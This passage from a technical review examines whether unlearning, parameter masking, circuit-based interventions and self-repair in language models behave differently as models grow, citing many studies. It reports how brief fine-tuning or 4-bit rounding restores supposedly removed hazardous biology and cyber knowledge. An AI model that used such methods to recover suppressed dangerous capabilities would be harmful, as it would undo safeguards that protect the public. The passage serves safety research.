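Suppose two of eight answers are clean. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each clean answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to the original.

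PURGE had a moderate effect on Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters). The model's score fell from 0.52 to 0.42 on questions about the target people, and from 0.60 to 0.48 on trick questions designed to elicit the same knowledge. Zaradoukas and colleagues then applied PURGE to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. After unlearning, the larger models scored higher on all three tests of the unwanted knowledge, while general abilities held steady at every size. The researchers conclude that unwanted information is harder to remove from larger models.

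Di Gennaro and colleagues tested the same three sizes plus the 7-billion-parameter version. They first fine-tuned each model on all of TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors, then tried to make it forget a tenth of the questions with MASC or SimNPO. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces.

Before unlearning, larger models had memorized more. In the fitted trend, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters doubled the score on the original questions and raised the score on reworded ones by about a third. Unlearning removed nearly all of that difference. After unlearning with SimNPO, the fitted score on the original questions was 0.38 at both sizes, and with MASC it was 0.39 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.41 at 7 billion. Over the same range, the score for retained abilities rose from about 0.42 to 0.62 with SimNPO and from 0.40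 to 0.60 with MASC. The researchers conclude that leftover memorization hardly depends on size and that larger models keep more of their useful abilities.

The flat trend comes from only four model sizes, which are too few to rule out a moderate rise or fall. But the two studies used the same model family and had three sizes in common, so neither the developer's practices nor the range of sizes can explain why their results disagree.

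### Metrics, stopping rules and data

The studies disagree partly because they treat prior knowledge differently. Zaradoukas and colleagues base their conclusion on scores after unlearning, but larger models usually know more about famous people before unlearning. If a small model falls from 20 to 15 and a large one falls from 50 to 35, the large model still scores more than twice as high, even though it has lost 30% of its score and the small model only 25%. Scores after unlearning can therefore rise with model size whether unlearning is easier, harder, or equally hard in larger models.

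The retained-ability scores in the study by Di Gennaro and colleagues have a similar weakness. A 7-billion-parameter model probably answers general questions better than a 0.5-billion-parameter one even before unlearning, so its higher score doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning harmed it less.

Their baseline scores suggest, though, that the largest model forgot more completely than the smallest. Before the models had seen any material on the invented authors, the smallest scored 0.20 on the questions and the largest 0.43, presumably because larger models write more plausible sentences that happen to share words with the right answer. After unlearning, both scored about 0.4, so the largest model was roughly back to its baseline while the smallest still scored twice its own. This comparison makes the large model look somewhat better than it should, because practice on the retained questions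 teaches any model the expected style of answer. A better baseline would be a model of each size fine-tuned only on the retained authors. The paper reports that score for Llama 2 7B (0.40) but not for the Qwen models.

Stopping rules could also make models of different sizes score alike. MASC compares the probability of each token in the unwanted answer with the probabilities of the ten most likely alternatives. On TOFU, a token is over the limit if it holds more than 70% of the combined probability of all eleven. Training stops when fewer than 47.5% of the tokens in a small sample are over the limit. Every model therefore stops at about the same degree of forgetting, which partly explains the similar scores across sizes. It can't be the whole explanation, because SimNPO has no such rule and its scores varied just as little with size.

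The most likely remaining cause is the data. The invented authors were new to every Qwen model, and the models learned them in a short round of fine-tuning. Famous people appear throughout the original training text, in many wordings and alongside related facts. The results from OLMo-7B suggest that such knowledge should be much harder to remove. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) similarly distinguishes undoing the effect of specific training examples from removing a concept that the model learned from many sources. Recently added knowledge might be no harder to remove from larger models, even if old, widely repeated knowledge is. Testing this would require running both methods on both kinds of data at all four sizes, with scores from before and after.

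Neither Qwen2.5 study establishes whether unlearning removed the knowledge. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that PURGE rewards a model for avoiding certain words and may only make the knowledge hard to retrieve. One of their examples is consistent with this. After unlearning, the model named the singer Marie Osmond's debut single as "Paper Rosie", which is close to the correct title, "Paper Roses".

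### Relearning

A relearning test checks for hidden knowledge by training the unlearned model a little more. If the knowledge is gone, the model should need about as much training to learn it as it would have needed the first time. If brief training on a few related texts brings the knowledge back, the model had most likely kept it.

Ataee and Triantafillou ran this test on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They applied several unlearning methods to four models, then trained the resulting models on 50 documents from the forget set for five rounds, or roughly 60 small updates. One of the methods was RMU, which disrupts a model's activations when it processes dangerous text. The table gives average accuracy on the two kinds of question, where guessing would give 25%.

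| Model | Original | After RMU | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.9% | 32.6% | 50.7% |
| Zephyr 7B | 54.6% | 26.5% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% | 29.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.8% | 71.9% | 72.0% |

In the three smaller models, RMU lowered scores by 18 to 28 points, and relearning restored about 99% of the drop. NPO lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by less, and relearning restored about 95% of that drop. The 50 documents are unlikely to have taught the models the answers from scratch, because versions of Llama 3.1 8B on which unlearning had no effect gained less than 1 point from them.

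Gradient ascent seemed to resist relearning in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy on the unlearned material stayed at the level of guessing. But the model's accuracy on general questions had fallen from 66% to 27%, also close to guessing, so it had largely lost the ability to answer questions of any kind. The relearning result alone would have made gradient ascent look like the most durable method.

Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much unlearning changed the models internally. For each weight, they calculated how strongly the model's loss on a text responds to a small change in that weight, and compared the values before and after unlearning. Among the methods they attacked in Llama 3.1 8B, those that caused larger internal changes on the dangerous text tended to show more recovery (rank correlation 0.65). Part of that correlation is trivial, because a method that changes nothing leaves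 nothing to recover. Still, it shows that a large internal change doesn't prove the knowledge was removed.

The changes also spread to neighbouring knowledge. One preference-based method altered Llama 3.1 8B's sensitivity to harmless biology and computing texts by 17.8%, compared with 7.6% for the target texts. Accuracy on the neighbouring questions fell by only 6.6%, so the unlearning would have looked fairly precise in behavioural tests alone.

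The results for Qwen3 32B are weak evidence that large models resist unlearning. Ten of the twelve methods left the model's accuracy on the dangerous questions essentially unchanged. One cut it by about 5 points, which relearning restored, and the other reduced the model to guessing on everything. But each method used a single setting for all four models, with the same learning rate and at most 500 updates, and nobody searched for a setting that worked on the 32-billion-parameter model. It was also the only model run at 4-bit precision.

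Accuracy scores may also have hidden some of the effect. Gradient ascent left Qwen3 32B's multiple-choice scores intact but made the model about ten times worse, by a standard measure, at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.

Unlearning results could differ just as much between two models of nearly the same size. A method called RSV barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the biology questions, from 69.8% to 70.5%, but cut Zephyr 7B's from 64.5% to 27.9%. As with editing, model families differ too much for results from one 32-billion-parameter model to show a trend with size.

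The evidence that unlearning is easy to reverse is therefore strong for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Rounding to 4 bits recovered unlearned knowledge in 7-billion-parameter models, and PURGE was tested against trick questions on a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Ataee and Triantafillou studied larger models, but unlearning mostly failed in them, so there was little to reverse. Relearning after RMU recovered the same share of the loss at 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, so nothing within the tested range suggests that relearning gets easier or harder as models grow.

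### Confining knowledge during training

Unlearning methods have to find knowledge that training has already spread through the network. Developers can instead control where the knowledge goes by reserving some parameters for a sensitive subject, training the model so that only those parameters learn it, and deleting them before release.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserved some attention heads and MLP units in each layer. When the model trains on text labelled as belonging to the sensitive subject, the method updates only the reserved parameters. When it trains on text labelled as harmless, the method switches those parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any parameter. After training, the developers set the reserved parameters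 to zero.

No filter catches all the sensitive text in the training data, and any document it misses trains the whole network. With selective gradient masking, the reserved parameters already handle the subject well, so they tend to absorb much of what the model learns from a missed document, and deleting those parameters removes that too. When some labels were wrong, selective gradient masking gave a better balance between forgetting and retained ability than filtering did.

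The researchers removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they had trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many updates as restoring it after unlearning with RMU. They tested the effect of size on even smaller models, with 8 to 64 million parameters, trained on simple stories in English and Spanish. Less of the unwanted language leaked into the remaining parameters as the models grew. This is one of the few results in which control improves with size, and it involves removing knowledge, not just suppressing it. But a model with 70 billion parameters is more than a thousand times as large as the biggest one in that comparison, and separating two languages is probably easier than separating dangerous biology from the biology that doctors need.

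Mixture-of-experts models have a natural place to put removable knowledge. A layer contains many parallel MLP blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A developer could send all text on a sensitive subject to one expert per layer and leave those experts out of the released model. But the attention heads process text on every subject, so they would also learn from the sensitive text unless training shielded them from it. To test whether this design works at scale, researchers would have to delete the experts from models of several sizes, retrain those models on the subject, and check whether they learn it faster than a model that had never read about it. A low score right after the deletion wouldn't be enough, because the model might only have lost its usual route to knowledge stored elsewhere.

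Both designs require developers to decide before training which knowledge they may want to remove. They can't help with a privacy request that arrives a year after release, or with existing large models.

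## Circuits in small and large models, and control through them

Unlearning methods change a model without explaining how it produces the unwanted answer. Circuit researchers try to find that explanation first, so that they can change only the components responsible.

Researchers can use a small model's circuit to control a large model only if three conditions hold. The large model must use the same algorithm, which studies of small models support fairly well. Researchers must also be able to find the components that carry out the algorithm, and in some tests this gets harder as models grow. Finally, changing those components must alter the behaviour without much other damage, and there is little evidence for this even in small models.

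### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit supplies the missing name at the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small arrives at it. They measured performance by the logit difference:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

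Across 100,000 such sentences, the average logit difference was 3.56, so the right name was typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e^3.56). The model gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of the sentences.

To find the heads behind this preference, they used path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. Then they repeated the first run, but replaced one head's direct contribution to the final scores with its contribution from the second run. If the logit difference fell sharply, that head had been passing information about the right name straight to the output. They then searched for the heads that influence those heads, and so on back towards the input.

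The researchers first found three "name-mover" heads late in the network, which attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. In a simulation of perfect attention to a name, each of these heads put that name among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Earlier heads detect that "John" appears twice, and another four heads use that signal to turn the name movers' attention away from "John", so the name movers copy the name that appears only once.

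The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. To test its faithfulness, meaning how well it does the task alone, the researchers ablated every head outside it and left all the MLP blocks in place. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps information about grammar but removes information about which name is repeated. The logit difference fell to 3.10:

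faithfulness = 3.10 / 3.56 = 87%

A circuit can score high and still be incomplete. A smaller circuit, which left out several of the 26 heads, came even closer to the full model's logit difference.

The faithfulness test also reverses the intervention needed for control. It removes everything except the circuit, while someone who wants to stop a behaviour removes the circuit and leaves everything else running. Wang and colleagues came closer to this with a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. The results were similar when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one kind. But when they searched for sets that would produce a mismatch, the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, almost as large as the full model's preference for the right name. Such mismatches can occur partly because backup heads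 take over when the name movers are ablated. Even with a detailed map of the circuit, the researchers could have badly misjudged the effect of removing part of it.

The circuit did help Wang and colleagues predict errors. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more mistakes. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could have thought of this test without the circuit.

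### The same algorithm in larger Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks were the indirect-object task, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, matching a verb to its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Path patching is too slow for hundreds of model versions, so they estimated the importance of every connection from gradients and took the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

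On the indirect-object task, the models from 160 million parameters upwards used much the same algorithm. The 70-million model never learned the task. The heads that copy the right name or suppress the wrong one accounted for more than 70% of the total effect of all components at that step, and for earlier steps the figure was generally above 50%. There were small differences between models. For example, the 160-million model didn't use the heads that directly detect a repeated token, while the larger ones did.

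The algorithm was more stable than the heads that carried it out. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped acting as one after about 30 billion, while other heads took over the role. An intervention on that head would then no longer have acted on a name mover, even though the model still solved the task with the same algorithm.

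Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. A larger circuit has more places to intervene, but it may still be a similar or smaller share of the network, because larger models have more components in total.

These tasks are easy, and nearly all the models performed about equally well on them by the end of training. The study therefore compares models of different sizes on tasks the small ones already do well. All the models also come from one family, trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may show a different pattern.

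### Finding the components again

If a larger model uses the same algorithm, researchers still have to locate its components, and the results of repeated searches overlap less as models grow. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted a circuit under five different input conditions in each of its Pythia models. In the 70-million-parameter model, 71% of the circuit appeared in all five extractions. The share fell steadily with size, to 14% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. However, the components that appeared in at least three extractions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest. The larger models seem to have several routes for the same computation, and different ones turn up in each search, so switching off the routes found in one search may leave others working.

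The circuit found for a task also depends on how the task is worded. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task. The average overlap between their most important connections (the number shared divided by the number in either circuit) was between 0.30 and 0.66. In Qwen2.5-7B, on a task that requires tracking which description belongs to which thing, one version's own circuit recovered 93% of the model's performance, while a circuit from another version recovered only 39%.

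The most direct attempt to carry circuits from small models to larger ones comes from Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. They gave every head and MLP block in a small model a score for its importance to a task. They then trained a matrix that converts the small model's scores into scores for the larger model's components:

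predicted scores in large model = scores in small model × W

During training, the large model runs with its low-scoring components pushed towards their activations on a corrupted prompt. Training adjusts W so that the model gives nearly its normal output while keeping as few components as possible. If W correctly matches corresponding parts, it should also find the circuit for a task it wasn't trained on.

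Each circuit's quality is its faithfulness averaged over many circuit sizes. The table gives the results for multiple-choice questions. "Direct" means the researchers searched for the circuit in the larger model itself. The last column is a ratio recalculated after subtracting the random score from the other two scores.

| Models | Transferred | Direct | Random | Transferred gain as share of direct gain |
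|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.25 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 0.28 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that circuits transfer less well as the gap in model size grows. They report that circuits transferred from a 1-billion-parameter model recover 103% of the direct search's score in a 3-billion model and 50% in an 8-billion model, without subtracting the random score. But the transferred circuits scored about the same in both models, and the percentage fell because the direct search worked much better in the larger one. In Qwen2.5, transfer barely beat chance even between models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the model family mattered more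 than the size gap. The transferred scores are also somewhat inflated because each is the best of several training setups.

Matching each layer in the small model to the layers in the larger one by relative depth alone did no better than chance on any of the six tasks. Learning W also takes a lot of work on the larger model. For multiple choice, the version trained only on other tasks used about 65,000 examples.

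*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports much better agreement between a small and a large model, with an overlap of 0.67 to 0.82 between circuits in Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Circuits in two models of very different sizes would then overlap more than circuits in a single model do when the wording of a task changes. The same table gives an overlap of 0.68 between GPT-2 and Llama on modular arithmetic, which is also surprisingly high for two such different models. The method pairs parts of the two models whose activations correlate, which may overstate the overlap, so these figures deserve little weight until someone reproduces them.

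Circuits may transfer even less well between developers. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits for the same tasks differed between architectures in models of about 1 billion parameters. Nobody has tested whether this is also true of models with 70 billion parameters or more, but if it is, researchers would have to analyse every frontier model separately.

### An ability that only the large model has

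Lieberum and colleagues couldn't have started from a small model, because the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter on four-option questions only 26% of the time, compared with 68% for the 70-billion version. When they scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, the 7-billion version rose to 32%, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't connect it to a letter. They confirmed this with artificial questions that required no knowledge, only matching an option to a given token, and again only the largest version beat guessing.

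In the 70-billion-parameter version, the researchers looked for components that directly raise the score of the correct letter. They found that 32 of the 5,120 attention heads and 13 of the 80 MLP blocks supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. To check these 45 components, they ran the model on one question but replaced the components' outputs with those from another question that had a different correct letter. The model then mostly chose the other question's correct letter.

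This gives some control over a large model using less than 1% of its components, but it isn't very useful because it requires a second question whose answer is the desired letter. The 45 components also act at the end of the process. Earlier parts of the network determine which answer is right, and the study has only preliminary evidence about those parts.

The most interesting of the 45 are "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right answer's letter and copy it to the output. The researchers suspected that these heads represent something like "the second item in the list". To test this, they simplified the heads, keeping only three dimensions of the signals used to pick a letter. The simplified heads worked as well as the originals on ordinary questions, and changing the punctuation between options made little difference. But when random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced A to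 D, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed to play no part, and even the unmodified model did badly. Someone using these heads to control Chinchilla's answers could therefore lose that control when a user labelled the options differently.

### Repairing errors in GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used a circuit from one model to correct errors in a larger one. They first found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium, which is about three times the size of GPT-2 small. It contained every kind of head that Wang and colleagues had described, but one kind worked differently. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of the right name, while the corresponding head in GPT-2 medium lowers the score of the wrong one.

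They then gave GPT-2 medium a different task. A typical prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. The model always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 (78%) were also among the most important for the indirect-object task. This compares two tasks in one model, so it doesn't measure how much of a circuit carries over from a small model to a larger one.

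The heads that the colour task didn't share included three that steer attention away from the wrong name in the indirect-object task, and the one that lowers its score. On the colour task, these four heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced them to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the three attention-steering heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the fourth gave 78.1%. The other heads also responded as expected from the indirect-object circuit, and the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours.

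The experimenter had to direct the heads to the wrong colours, which requires already knowing the right answer. The experiment is still good evidence that researchers understood part of GPT-2 medium through a circuit from GPT-2 small. It also showed that the fault was in the signal reaching the heads, since they worked once they received the right one. A usable repair would have to produce that signal from the prompt.

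The same plan might be harder to carry out in larger GPT-2 models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each of the two tasks and found that the tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Many of the heads still had the same function, so the algorithm may have survived while the particular heads changed. The researchers didn't attempt the repair in either model.

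### Training only the circuit

Researchers can also train a circuit instead of setting attention by hand. They find the circuit for a task, freeze the rest of the model and fine-tune only the circuit, hoping to improve the model on that task without losing its other abilities.

Several recent methods work this way. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) adapts 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models to languages with little training text by changing only the heads in a circuit and some rescaling weights, about 2.4% of all parameters. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) strengthens the components that support correct mathematical reasoning. *RESCUE* (2026) instead looks for a circuit that causes errors, checks that ablating it corrects wrong answers without making correct ones wrong, and then trains only the MLP weights in that circuit.

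If fine-tuning only a circuit's components works better than ordinary fine-tuning, the choice of components may not be the reason. Freezing most of a model limits how much training can change it, whichever parts are trained. The fair comparison is with fine-tuning an equally large random selection of components.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, made that comparison in Mistral-7B. They trained the model on one of five tasks, including arithmetic and judging whether a film review is positive, while trying to preserve its performance on general science questions. They trained the whole model in one version, only the 800 components in the task's circuit (roughly a fifth of the total) in another, and 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts in a third. On arithmetic, training the circuit worked better than training the whole model, but no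 better than training the random components.

The researchers then varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000. They report that the circuit worked best, and overtook the random selection, at 3,000 to 3,500 components, or nearly 80% of the model, which is hardly a circuit. But the best size means little, because accuracy on arithmetic stayed between 71% and 76% for circuits of every size and between 72% and 75% for random selections. The more reliable finding is that using the circuit instead of a random selection made almost no difference.

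*CircuitKIT* (2026) reached the same conclusion with Llama 3.2 3B, tested on yes-or-no questions about short passages. Training the 30% of weights that a circuit ranked highest gave no better results than training a random 30%. Both preserved the model's general ability to predict text much better than training all the weights did. On a measure of that ability where lower is better, the model scored 11.05 before this training, 12.0 to 14.1 after circuit-guided training, 11.7 to 13.9 after training random weights, and 14.2 to 22.0 after training all the weights.

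Chen and colleagues think the circuit fails as a guide because it describes the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning moves the computation elsewhere. In both Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, the important connections shifted considerably during fine-tuning, especially those involving attention heads, even on tasks that the model already answered perfectly. Freezing everything outside the original circuit may therefore freeze components that the model would have learned to use. The researchers also fully fine-tuned a copy of the model, found the circuit in that copy, and used it to choose which components to train in the original. This did better on arithmetic. It isn't practical, because it requires doing the full fine-tuning first, but it suggests that a circuit could be a good guide if researchers could predict where it will end up.

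MLP components moved less, so circuits should be more useful for changing knowledge than for changing skills. The results suggest this is true, though the advantage is small. After circuit-guided unlearning of dangerous biology, Mistral-7B got 73.6% of the questions wrong, compared with 71.6% after unlearning with random components and 68.5% with all components. The circuit's advantage over random components was only 0.3 points for continuing a repeated sequence, a skill that relies mainly on attention.

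These tests stop at 8 billion parameters because, according to Chen and colleagues, circuits are difficult to find in very large models. Even at 3 and 7 billion parameters, a circuit was hardly better than a random selection, so the tests don't show a success in small models that larger models might fail to match.

### Attention design and model size

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that how hard a model's circuits are to work with depends more on the design of its attention than on its size. This challenges the assumption that circuits become harder to work with as models grow.

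An attention head computes a query for the current token and compares it with a key for each earlier token. The better the match, the more it copies of that token's value, a vector of information. In the original design, which Pythia uses, every head computes its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Many other recent models also share them, so if sharing makes circuits simpler, frontier models could be easier to control than older research suggests.

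Venkatesh ranked the heads in six models by importance and ablated them one by one until performance on a task fell by 80%. The table shows how many ablations this took. The facts used were either ones that the particular model knew or a smaller set that every model in its family knew.

| Model | Indirect object | Repeated sequences | Facts the model knew | Facts the family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
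| Pythia 160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The table is evidence against the idea that circuits simply spread out as models grow. In Pythia, the number of ablations rises with size for repeated sequences (though the smallest model can't do that task) but not for the other tasks. For the shared facts, the trend is downward when ablations are measured as a fraction of all heads, from 135 of 144 (94%) in the smallest Pythia model to 93 of 1,024 (9%) in the largest.

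It is much less clear that attention design explains the gap between the families. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, training methods and the way they split text into tokens. Their prompts on the fact task differed too, since Pythia had to complete a sentence and Qwen2.5 had to answer a question. With only two families, any difference between them could explain the gap. Venkatesh acknowledges that separating the possible causes would require models trained identically except for their attention.

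The ablations may not be equivalent either. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven heads share each set of keys and values. If one ablation removes a shared set, it disables seven heads, so six ablations could disable up to 42, more than the 28 heads it took to do the same damage in Pythia 6.9B.

Ablating one head in the first layer of the two larger Qwen2.5 models is enough to disrupt both the indirect-object task and factual recall. Every later layer builds on what the first layer adds to the residual stream, so removing part of it may simply break the model. Venkatesh also ablated random heads from the middle layers, which did no harm, but this doesn't rule out general damage because fewer layers depend on those heads. Testing whether the model could still write ordinary text would be a better check. The ablation also set the head's values to zero, a method that Wang and colleagues had abandoned in GPT-2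 small because it gave noisy results. However, Qwen2.5-1.5B clearly favored the wrong name after the ablation, which suggests a more specific effect, since a model that had lost all information about the names should not strongly favor either one.

The reported numbers also conflict. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the results table lists one ablation, but the text gives both one and eight. According to the text, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy drops 97.2% when a single shared set of keys and values is removed, but according to the table that reports the drop, it comes from removing every head in the first layer. Venkatesh's claim that factual recall becomes more concentrated between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters depends on the smallest model needing eight ablations, because if it needs only one, the number of ablations doesn't change with size.

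Even if Venkatesh is right about concentration, a single critical head might be a poor way to control a model. Ablating it in Qwen2.5 disrupts both name tracking and factual recall, so ablation couldn't remove just one fact or correct just one kind of error. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B also use grouped-query attention, and in Mistral-7B training a circuit was hardly better than training random components. To learn how concentration relates to control, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with each attention design, ablate the circuit for one task, and measure how much performance drops on all the other tasks.

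## Redundancy and self-correction in larger models

Ablating a component or adding a steering vector may change a model's behaviour less than expected because the rest of the model compensates. Larger models have more heads that could take over a task and more layers in which to undo a change, so they might compensate better than small ones.

Two separate processes could be involved, self-repair and self-correction. Self-repair happens within one forward pass, the run through the layers that produces one token, while self-correction happens in the text, when a model writes something off-topic and then returns to the question. In the only direct comparison of model sizes, self-repair was weaker in larger models. Explicit self-correction was most common in the largest model tested, but rare even there.

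### Direct and total effect

A head's direct effect is the amount by which its output alone raises the score of the right answer. The total effect is how far the score falls when researchers ablate the head and let all the later components respond. Self-repair is the difference between the two:

self-repair = direct effect − fall in score after ablation

Suppose a head adds 3 logits to the right answer. If later components restore 70% of that, or 2.1 logits, when the head is ablated, the answer's logit falls by only 0.9. A researcher who ranks heads by ablation would place this head below one that adds 1 logit and isn't compensated for. Ablating the head would also suppress the answer less than its 3-logit contribution suggests. Losing 3 logits cuts the answer's odds against a rival whose logit stays fixed by a factor of 20, while losing 0.9 cuts them by a factor of about 2.5.

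### The Hydra effect and its causes

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In some cases a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

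Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which could teach the other parts to fill in. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still repaired itself.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair across several model families and sizes but reported no trend with size. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overshot, and the model predicted the next token better without the head.

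Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from other components taking over. Before a model converts the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor falls and whatever remains counts for more. Suppose the right answer has a score of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5. Ablation leaves 14.5, but if the divisor falls by 2%, the score is about 14.8, which recovers more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect.

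Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of what looks like backup is something else. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons in steps, from its normal value through zero to its reverse, and measured the response of 81 later components. A backup that switches on when the main component fails should stay flat at first and then jump. But 68 of the 81 responded roughly in a straight line:

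contribution = baseline + slope × signal

Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well. Of the 68 components, 52 had a negative slope. These 52, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, always push against the main signal, but push less when it weakens. The researchers had selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, though, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

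A counterweight would produce the same figures as the earlier example. If the head adds 3 logits and the counterweight removes 0.7 for each of them, or 2.1 in total, the net gain is 0.9. Ablating the head eliminates both contributions, so the score falls by 0.9. The drop is smaller than the direct effect of 3 because that figure overstated how much the head achieved in the intact model, not because another component took over the head's work.

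### Pythia from 410 million to 12 billion parameters

If larger models had more spare pathways, they should restore more of what the same damage removes. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested this on the indirect-object task in six Pythia models. In each, they ablated heads that retrieve the right name until they had removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell. The table gives their results, and the share restored is calculated from the two columns before it. The last column is the smallest number of heads that supplied 90% of the helpful response from attention.

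| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in preference | Share restored | Responding heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 9 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 1 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 14 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 19 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 32 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 34 |

The three smaller models favored the right name slightly more after the damage than before it, while the two largest recovered only about a third of the drop. More heads respond in the larger models, and when Gupta and colleagues held those heads at their original outputs in the 12-billion-parameter model, the drop grew by 0.30 logits. But the overall response was small. They suggest that changes in different heads may partly cancel out, but they didn't test this.

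Weaker suppression also contributes. In the smallest model, two heads that suppress the leading name normally subtract an amount equal to about 25% of the final preference, so ablation can release a lot of suppression. In the largest model, the figure is about 5%.

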